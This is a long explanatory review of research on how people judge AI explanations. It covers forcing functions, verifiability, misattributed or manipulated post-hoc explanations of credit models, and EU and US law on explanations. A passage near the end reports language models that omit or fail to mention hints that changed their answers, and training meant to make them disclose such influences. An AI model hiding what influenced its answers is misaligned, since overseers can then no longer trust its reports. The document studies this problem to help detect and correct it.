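People reported errors more readily when most of them rejected the verdict, even in reasoning that the researchers considered sound. This resembles belief bias, and it did not make them much better at finding real errors. Reports were 51 percentage points more common for contradictory reasoning than for sound reasoning with the standard verdict, and 55 points more common with the opposite verdict. The 27% may not all be bias, though, because a reader with good reason to reject a conclusion can reasonably suspect a mistake in the argument for it.

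Kim and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence against confirmation bias. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered wrongly, so Theta's wrong answers usually matched what people would have guessed. This explains why participants accepted more wrong answers than correct ones when they saw no explanation or sources. If explanations mainly strengthened existing beliefs, they should have raised acceptance more for wrong answers. But without sources, explanations raised acceptance by 5 points for wrong answers and 11 points for correct ones. However, acceptance of wrong answers was already high, which left less room for an increase, and the researchers did not record what each participant believed.

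In the exam study, participants who said they knew the solution had to give their own answer before seeing R1's. Palod and colleagues could therefore have compared how these participants responded to explanations that supported their answer and to ones that opposed it. But the published results group participants by how well they knew the problem, not by whether R1 agreed with them.

Two 2026 studies did establish people's views first: the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues and the experiment with matched explanations by Yang and colleagues. But neither compared people who saw a language model's arguments with people who didn't.

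*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) comes closer to the classic experiments on confirmation bias. As in the 2, 4, 6 task, participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and an AI gave them examples. By default, GPT tended to make people more certain of their existing guess, much as it did when instructed to confirm their ideas. Other participants received random sequences that followed the true rule, so they saw numbers that violated their expectations. Every example a confirming AI gives may be accurate, so checking its statements one by one would not reveal the problem.

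## Which ways of presenting explanations help people judge them?

In most of the experiments so far, people saw an AI's answer and its explanation together, then accepted or rejected the answer. Designers can change that task by making people decide before they see the answer, turning the explanation into a question, presenting evidence for every option, or making the answer easier to check. Most of these designs try to make people read more critically, so they are better suited to ambiguous explanations than to misattributed ones.

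### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and tried to make each meal healthier by replacing one ingredient, ideally the one highest in carbohydrates, with another of similar flavour.

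In one design, participants made their choices before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise them. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, it appeared only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and showed how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested removing a different one.

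| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but in cases where the AI was wrong, people still did much better without it. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with a forcing step and 30% without one, but the difference was not significant. None of the three steps worked significantly better than the others.

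Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also made people reject some good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with a forcing step. The AI was right about three times as many meals as it was wrong about, so this five-point loss cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the meals it got wrong.

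People who enjoy demanding mental work may benefit more than others. Among these participants, the share who got the whole task right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved at choosing which ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to adopt.

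Deciding first keeps the AI's answer from influencing a person's initial judgement, but it may also make her more attached to it, as Spillner and colleagues suggested. A loan officer who has already decided to refuse an applicant may be quicker to read "Income: −0.15" as support. In this experiment, deciding first did no worse than waiting or clicking. But the published analysis does not compare suggestions that matched people's first choices with suggestions that contradicted them, so it can't show whether confirmation bias increased.

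The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to find. Anyone who compared the photograph with the list of recognised ingredients could see, for example, that the rice was missing from the list.

### Warnings, hints and displays of uncertainty

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether further steps help people who have already decided for themselves. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice always included reasons, and the researchers made it correct about half the time.

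One group saw the advice unaltered. A second group saw it with an added sentence reminding them to verify it. A third group saw red shading on words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw advice that never stated its answer, so they had to work it out from the argument.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Appropriate reliance then means switching to the AI's answer if it is better and otherwise keeping one's own. The results for the logic questions were:

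| Version of the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words shaded | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Shading and unstated answers made people reject significantly more of the wrong advice. They also seem to have made people follow less of the correct advice, although those decreases were not significant. If the figures for shading are accurate, people followed correct advice 14 points less often and rejected wrong advice 18 points more often. Shading would therefore reduce mistaken decisions only if the AI was right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements, and most useful systems are right more often than that.

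People who saw the plain reminder were 1.62 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw unaltered advice (p = 0.04). This was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of that ratio, so it may be due to chance. The reminder did not produce a similar improvement in the estimation task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

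In the estimation task, the researchers left out the final calculation instead of the answer. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02), so they weren't knowingly guessing.

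Displays of uncertainty can be ambiguous too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff saw forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many colleagues would be absent. A shaded band around each forecast line showed the range of likely values, so a wider band meant less certainty. When asked to find the most or least certain days, many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point and ignored its width, even though a note explained how to read it. Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 3.94 out of 7 with the band and 5.00 without it.

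Expressing the AI's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "the system is wrong in 3 out of 10 cases like this", may work better. In a skin cancer screening task by Cao and colleagues, which Rollwagen's team cites, people relied on the AI more appropriately and were less influenced by confirmation bias when it expressed uncertainty this way. A frequency would remind readers that the system could be wrong, a possibility that confirmation bias leads them to neglect. However, the figure must be accurate, and it doesn't explain the system's reasons.

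### Questions in place of statements

An explanation can also take the form of a question. Instead of saying "this claim is false because its author sells supplements", an AI might ask, "If the author sells supplements, does it follow that the claim is false?" The reader then has to judge whether the reason supports the conclusion. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in which Danry, Pataranutaporn, Mao and Maes found that such questions helped people judge the logic of arguments more accurately than causal explanations did.

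In Danry's later experiment with news headlines, some explanations did not logically support the verdict. A question directs people's attention to that gap, so it could also help when an explanation is ambiguous. For example, a loan officer who is asked whether a low income means that an applicant will default may notice that she doesn't know how the model used income.

But the question presupposes that the stated reason is the one the model used. If the bank's model actually used the applicant's postcode, asking whether her income justifies a refusal will lead the officer to examine the wrong reason more carefully. The officer may even trust the model more after concluding that income is a good reason.

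### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023) proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (cited in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2024). The system presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the decision to the person, rather than recommending an answer and then justifying it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could see which findings support that diagnosis, which count against it, and how well the findings fit bronchitis.

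This could reduce confirmation bias because the doctor has no recommendation to agree with and sees how well the same evidence fits the alternatives. But she can still give more weight to the evidence she likes. If each finding is ambiguous, a longer list gives her more to choose from. Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that designs that demand more engagement also take time and effort.

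The experiments described earlier tested parts of this idea. In the study of COVID-19 claims by Gong and colleagues, contradictory explanations without an overall verdict hardly improved accuracy. Two-sided explanations of exam answers made readers less likely to accept wrong answers, but readers still saw the AI's own answer. Neither study tested Miller's full proposal, in which people explore the evidence for their own hypotheses. The results suggest that presenting both sides is not enough if readers can't tell which is stronger.

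The paper on contrastive explanations reports that explanations designed to address people's likely misconceptions can improve their own decision-making skills. For a reader with a firm but mistaken belief, an explanation that addresses that belief may be more useful than a balanced list.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Solving a large maze may take a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quick. When answers are this easy to check, even a poor AI can be useful. In one of their examples, someone who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and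 otherwise solves the problem herself, she will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

Whether an explanation lets people confirm the AI's answer without reading everything else matters more than the form it takes. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlights in a film review might pick out praise for the special effects even though the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible, so people would still have to read the rest of the review to check the AI's answer.

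Fok and Weld examine 29 tasks from earlier studies to see whether people with AI explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, they outperformed both, but people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stronger test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

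Fok and Weld also question how researchers measure reliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both applicants will repay, but one later defaults. By the usual measure, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in one case and too much in the other, although she had the same information in each. They would instead ask whether she had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. This distinction matters most in decisions about loans, parole and medicine, where nobody can check the outcome at the time.

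### What checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), one of the five successful studies, attributes overreliance partly to how people choose to spend effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will just accept the answer. A good explanation makes checking much easier.

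They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting did not measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it did in mazes of 50 by 50, which were much harder to solve without help.

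In the second experiment, the explanation described the path in words, such as "left, up, right". This list contained the same information as the highlighting but was tedious to follow, and overreliance was about the same as with no explanation. In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject a wrong answer when they can see the error at a glance.

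People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. These results support Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that overreliance is not inevitable.

However, the researchers designed the explanations so that every mistake left a visible sign. Misattribution is also impossible in a maze, because nobody can draw a legal path from the start to an exit that isn't connected to it. The participants checked the path against the maze, so it didn't matter how the AI had found it. Few real decisions can be checked this way. For example, a loan officer cannot confirm from an applicant's income that she will repay the loan.

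### Reasons that do not make checking easier

In the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues tested explanations in a more realistic task. Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants. Participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a rota, such as giving a nurse the day off. They did this once with only the suggestions and once with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

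Participants accepted an average of 4.44 of the AI's suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them (p = 0.729), and their confidence was almost the same. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it could not measure whether anyone relied on the AI too much. But in interviews, most participants who had paid attention to the reasons called them useful, and some said the reasons made them more willing to act on the suggestions.

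Eye tracking showed that the share of viewing time participants spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the rota itself fell from 73% to 65%, a change that was not visible in the acceptance figures. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons replaced independent checking and served mainly as reassurance, like the placebic explanations in the diet app. This is plausible, because a reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" does not help anyone check whether a shift has too many nurses. But part of the change in attention was inevitable, since adding text to one area of the screen gives people more to read there. The researchers found no reliable change in the number of seconds spent on the rota.

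### Does the order of good and bad explanations matter?

First impressions could also bias how people judge explanations. If the first few look sound, a user may trust the system and stop looking for faults. Shuffling the order would be an easy remedy. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is needed when people inspect explanations to correct a model.

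Researchers showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a model had detected a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, some people saw most of the misplaced boxes early, some saw most of them late, and others saw them spread evenly. Order made a clear difference only for misplaced boxes on photographs where the face was hard to find. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen many mistakes early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

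The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed that the model had been updated in between. The quality of the model's boxes in the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it in the second. Order did not affect people's ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness in either experiment.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order is not a serious problem for this kind of work. But an earlier study they cite, by Nourani and colleagues (2021), found that people who saw correct answers first relied on the AI too much. The difference may be due to the tasks. Pesenti's participants could usually check a box by looking for the face, so they had less need to rely on their general impression of the model. Order affected agreement only where checking was hardest.

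### Showing people that a model may be biased

A designer can add information about the model instead of changing how people read an explanation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. The 48 participants decided whether to release people based on their criminal records, photographs and personal details. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. The chart also showed how much each feature contributed to the bias.

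Such a chart could expose a misattributed explanation, because an officer who reads that a recommendation rests on previous convictions would also see that the model treats Black and white candidates differently. However, participants agreed with 58.85% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.61% with it (p = 0.305). Half the charts indicated low bias and half high bias, so people may have agreed more in one case and less in the other, which the average would not show.

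The paper's main claim is that the charts made people's own decisions fairer. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between accuracy for Black and for white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap was smallest with the charts. But participants also judged more cases in that condition, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of cases grows. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's ethnicity, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy. Luck alone would still produce the gaps in the last column:

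| Condition | Cases per person | Average gap (percentage points) | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

The gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so the study gives little reason to think that the charts made decisions fairer. The gaps between men and women followed the same pattern. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers of cases made no significant difference in a simulation they ran beforehand, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation. Giving every condition the same number of cases would settle the matter.

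The researchers also generated the charts at random, because they had no real model to describe. The study therefore could not test whether accurate information about bias helps people recognise a biased recommendation. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so even accurate charts might have misled some of them.

### Why careful reading cannot expose a missing feature

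Suppose a hurried loan officer is satisfied by 90% of the explanations from sound models and 80% of those from unsound ones. Her approval is weak evidence that a model is sound, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Now suppose the bank makes her decide before seeing each explanation and then answer a question about it. She notices more vague reasons and contradictions, and is satisfied by 85% of the explanations from sound models but only 40% of those from unsound ones. The ratio rises to about 2.1 because she uses more of the information in the same explanations.

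This works only if sound and unsound models produce different explanations. Suppose one model refuses an applicant because of her income and another refuses her because of her postcode, but the explanation method attributes both decisions to income. The officer sees the same sentence either way. Because that sentence is equally likely under either model, she cannot use it to work out which one she has, even if she waits 30 seconds, commits to an answer first or considers arguments on both sides. In the simplest case that Lakkaraju and Bastani constructed, the explanation had perfect fidelity, so checking it against the model's past decisions would not have helped.

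Reading explanations more carefully may increase misplaced trust. An officer who examines the reasons and finds them sensible may be more confident in the model than one who only skims them, even though she has learned nothing more about what information the model used.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If people can confirm that an answer is right, as with a path through a maze or a fact in an encyclopedia, they can act on it even if the stated reasons are not the AI's own. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people understand an AI over time, and they treat auditing as a separate use of explanations. People who approve a lending or bail model are deciding about the system, so they need to verify which features it uses, and they can't learn that from a correct prediction.

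Readers need evidence from outside the explanation to detect a missing feature. Some of the German bank's customers had this evidence because they knew their own finances. Students who could query the bail model got it from the software, which gave true answers.

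## How can explanations be tied to the real reasons?

People cannot find a feature that an explanation leaves out, however carefully they read it, so evidence of the model's real reasons has to come from the model itself. The most direct way to get that evidence is to use a model simple enough for people to read.

### Models that people can read

Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Readers can see that the first rule uses sex, which a post-hoc explanation could have omitted.

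Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, the difference in accuracy between readable and more complex models is often negligible, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Bordt and colleagues later trained both kinds of model for another purpose, and their results mostly support Rudin. On the German credit data, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was right in 74% of cases, and a model that combines many decision trees was right in 76%. On a diabetes dataset, the simpler model was right in 71% of cases and the more complex one in 74%.

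These datasets are small, and the researchers were not trying to find the best model of either kind. Two percentage points may also matter to a large lender, since that means 20,000 extra mistakes in a million decisions. The objection is stronger for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little and a short list of rules is unlikely to work.

Readable models also have to stay small. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) notes that decision trees can do without post-hoc explanations only if people can understand the trees. A loan officer could inspect every branch of a 500-branch tree and still not be able to say what it does overall.

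Even a short points table shows which features a model uses but not what they stand for. If the table deducts ten points for certain postcodes, an applicant can see the deduction but not whether those postcodes stand in for ethnicity. The bank also decides which features go into the table. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the provider has a motive to mislead.

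### Reporting where explanations disagree

A bank that keeps a complex model could show several explanations together and point out where they differ. If SHAP ranks income first and LIME ranks postcode first, the loan officer learns that neither ranking is settled. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists combining explanations among the defences against manipulation.

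Averaging the results of different explanation methods can hide a useful disagreement between them. Suppose one method gives postcode a share of −0.20 and income −0.12, while another gives postcode 0 and income −0.14. The averages are −0.10 for postcode and −0.13 for income, so income ranks first even though one method put postcode well ahead. An officer who saw both lists would know to investigate the postcode.

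Showing every explanation is not practical either, so somebody has to choose which ones the applicant sees. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data, which have only 20 features.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are right. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared SHAP explanations of a model that was 96% accurate with those of a model trained on random labels, which was 36% accurate. The two sets of explanations were hard to tell apart. If a second method had the same weakness, its agreement with SHAP would not be evidence that the explanations were right.

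### Changing one feature at a time

An intervention test changes one input, keeps the others the same and checks whether the decision changes. The cue test for language models works this way. An intervention test would also reveal the misattribution in the example Lakkaraju and Bastani constructed, where the explanation had perfect fidelity but used x₁, while the model used x₂. Changing x₂ alone produces someone like person C, for whom the model and its explanation give different predictions.

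The test is less useful if the model relies on a proxy. For example, two banks each receive 1,000 applications from group X and 1,000 from group Y, and group is a prohibited feature. Half of each group has a high income. In group X, 90% of applicants live in the north of the city and 10% in the south, and in group Y the shares are reversed. Income does not depend on district.

Both banks approve everyone with a high income. Bank A also approves people with low incomes if they belong to group X, while Bank B also approves them if they live in the north. Both tell rejected applicants that their income was too low. An examiner would find:

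| Test | Bank A (uses group) | Bank B (uses district) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change if only the group changes | 50% | 0% |
| Decisions that change if only the district changes | 0% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group X | 100% | 95% |
| Approval rate, group Y | 50% | 55% |

Changing the group shows that Bank A uses it, but reveals no problem at Bank B. Changing the district shows that Bank B uses district, but not that district stands in for group. Only the approval rates, which differ by 40 percentage points, show that.

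But a gap in outcomes does not prove that a model uses a proxy. If 70% of group X and 40% of group Y had high incomes, a bank that looked only at income would approve those same percentages. The examiner could control for income by comparing only people with low incomes. The income-only bank would approve none of them, while Bank B approves 90% of those in group X and 10% in group Y.

If the examiner also compares only low-income people in the same district, Bank B's gap disappears, because the bank treats everyone in the south alike. The result therefore depends on whether district is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. The test cannot determine that, and a bank and its critics will probably disagree about it.

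Intervention tests can also miss a real reason when another reason leads to the same decision. A model might reject any applicant who belongs to group Y and any applicant who attended a school that only group Y attends. If the examiner changes an applicant's group but not the school, the model still rejects the applicant, so group wrongly appears to have made no difference. The examiner would have to change both.

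Some altered records also look unlike any real applicant. Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider can change how a model treats such records without affecting its decisions about real people. A dishonest bank could use this to pass the test. Approval rates for real applicants are harder to fake, because the bank would have to change whom it approves.

Comparing those rates requires data on ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics, which European law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception had covered providers of high-risk systems. It now extends to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary.

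### Training language models to report what influenced them

Researchers can also use intervention tests to train a model. Cheah and colleagues changed a question by inserting either a neutral word, such as "secretly", or a hint, such as a teacher's opinion. They recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer, then had the model explain its answer to the altered question. The explanation received a point only if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't.

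The insertion had changed the answer in half the cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn a point only half the time. The reward also gives nothing to an innocent-looking explanation that omits an insertion that changed the answer, unlike the penalty Google applied by accident, which discouraged open talk of shortcuts.

Training on inserted words raised the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If missed mentions and false mentions were equally common, a correlation of 0.536 would mean that explanations mentioned the word in about 77% of the cases where it mattered and 23% of those where it didn't. A mention would then multiply the odds that the word had mattered by about 3.3, which makes it useful but far from reliable evidence.

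For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for a different training method, which taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so one pair may be a reporting error. Models that learned to recognise an influence with this second method still usually failed to mention it when they explained their answers, and often gave generic explanations instead.

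The main weakness is that the skill hardly carried over from one kind of influence to another. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints. Qwen showed no comparable transfer, and neither model's skill carried over from hints to inserted words. A bank that trained its model to report the influence of a customer's stated opinions could not assume the model would also report the influence of a postcode.

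The gains may also be partly an artefact of the labelling. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions affected the model's answers, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. A word that altered the original model's answer might have no effect on the trained model's. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement could reflect the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than more honest disclosure.

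Both models have only eight billion parameters. Training also shortened their explanations, which may leave out context a human reviewer needs. Even if the training succeeded completely, it would not show whether a reported feature was a proxy.

### When the provider has a reason to mislead

These remedies are most useful to an organisation that wants to know how its model works. Bordt and colleagues argue against post-hoc explanations from lenders that would rather keep that hidden. They start from the applicant's need for a true explanation, without which she cannot contest the decision or do better next time.

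They then argue that a complex model has no single true explanation, so the lender can choose the explanation method, its settings and the data it uses for comparison. The lender can also choose the model. On the diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations. For a typical applicant in the credit data, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

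A lender could easily exploit this freedom through its choice of comparison data. Interventional SHAP measures each feature against a reference group. If the lender compares a woman only with other women, her sex gets a share of exactly zero, even if the model deducts points for it. Comparing her with all applicants would reveal the deduction. The lender could defend the first choice by saying that it compared similar applicants.

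An outside examiner could check whether the explanations match the model, but only if she can submit test cases and see the decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that she should then ignore the explanations and test the decisions for discrimination directly. With access to the source code and training data, she could run more tests, but she still could not tell which of several reasonable explanations is correct. They conclude that society should rely on outside testing, or ban complex models where it is unwilling to give their owners this much discretion.

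Even if no single explanation is correct, some are false. For example, an intervention test can show that a lender blamed a refusal on income when its model ignores income. The freedom that Bordt and colleagues describe is greatest when several features affected the decision and the lender chooses which to emphasise.

The explanation is also redundant only for someone who can test the model. An applicant usually can't, and has to decide whether to complain from one letter. Requiring the lender to give a reason in that letter is still useful, because even if it is misleading, an authority can later compare it with the model.

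Applicants could also run tests themselves. The Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?* reports that a German expert group thought explanations could help consumers under certain conditions. One suggestion is an online form that lets people change the data they entered. A refused applicant might enter a different postcode and see whether the decision changed. This would be a small intervention test, but the lender would still decide which fields people could change, and applicants would have to trust that the form used the real model.

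The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is also sceptical. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), it accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but doubts that post-hoc explanations are secure and reliable enough for official assessments of AI products or for consumer protection. According to a summary by the industry association Silicon Saxony, *BSI* (2025), the problems include that methods disagree with each other and that explanations are easy to manipulate.

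The BSI's view matters because the paper is partly addressed to the experts working out how to apply the AI Act. If those experts accepted a SHAP chart as proof that a credit model is fair, a lender could pass the assessment by choosing comparison data that makes the model look fair.

### The European right to information about automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does.

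The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC)'s *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) discusses the case of a woman who could not get a phone contract because an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company that rated her refused to explain the rating, partly because it said it had to protect trade secrets. The court required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually used to produce her rating.

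The word "actual" largely rules out misattributed explanations. If a model based its decision on postcode, a letter citing income does not describe how the model reached its result, even if a rule about income predicts 98% of the decisions.

A selective explanation is harder to rule out. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, meaning one that tells someone how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Bank A could truthfully tell a woman from group Y that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that belonging to group X would also have been enough. If a counterfactual is true and changes only one feature, the model must use that feature, but the explanation can still omit others that the model uses.

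BEUC argues that an explanation must contain enough information for consumers to recognise a possible violation of their rights. Bank A's letter would fail that standard. BEUC represents consumer groups and reads the ruling generously, but it relies on the Court's own holding that people need the information to contest a decision effectively.

The applicant has little chance of discovering that the letter is false, but a data protection authority or a court has a better chance. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets must give the disputed information to one of these bodies, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The body could compare the letter with the model if it has staff who know how.

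### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide them, not the company that built it.

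Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require a fully automated decision. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a lender could not avoid the duty just by having a loan officer sign the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. This will probably limit its practical effect, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

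Article 86 seems to apply from 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the main requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027. But the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. The Act's general starting date therefore still covers it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date did not change.

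On a literal reading, the right therefore already exists. But a bank could object that the rules classifying credit scoring as high-risk have been postponed, so no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose. The text does not settle this. Banks may also qualify for an exemption for older systems. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that left its credit model unchanged might therefore avoid the duty for years.

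The Act's third chapter requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but the postponement delays that duty until December 2027. A bank may therefore have to explain decisions before its supplier has to help it understand them. The loan officers at the German bank were in a similar position when they turned a few unclear bullet points into familiar reasons.

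A misattributed explanation does not seem to comply with Article 86, because it gets the main elements of the decision wrong. But the article sets no test of accuracy and does not mention fidelity. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, notes that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. A bank could believe in good faith that a SHAP chart or a surrogate rule with 98% fidelity was enough.

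People who suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. BEUC wants official guidelines to link explanations to complaints, so that someone first asks for an explanation and then complains if it suggests a violation. This would work well for vague or contradictory explanations but badly for misattributed ones, which look acceptable and give nobody a reason to complain. An authority would catch those only by testing models without waiting for complaints.

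### The American rule for refused borrowers

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may request them. Saying that she did not reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

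This rules out a misattributed explanation more clearly than either European text does. If a lender's model scored postcode and not income, the lender may not cite income, however closely a rule based on income matches the model's decisions. Bank A could not rely on a selective explanation either, because it would have to state that the applicant's group was a principal reason, and so admit to illegal discrimination. Bank B would only have to name the district, and the notice would not show whether the district was a proxy for the applicant's group.

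The rule allows lenders to give ambiguous reasons. They do not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the lender does not say it was too short. An applicant who reads "income" cannot tell whether the lender thought it was too low, too irregular or impossible to verify.

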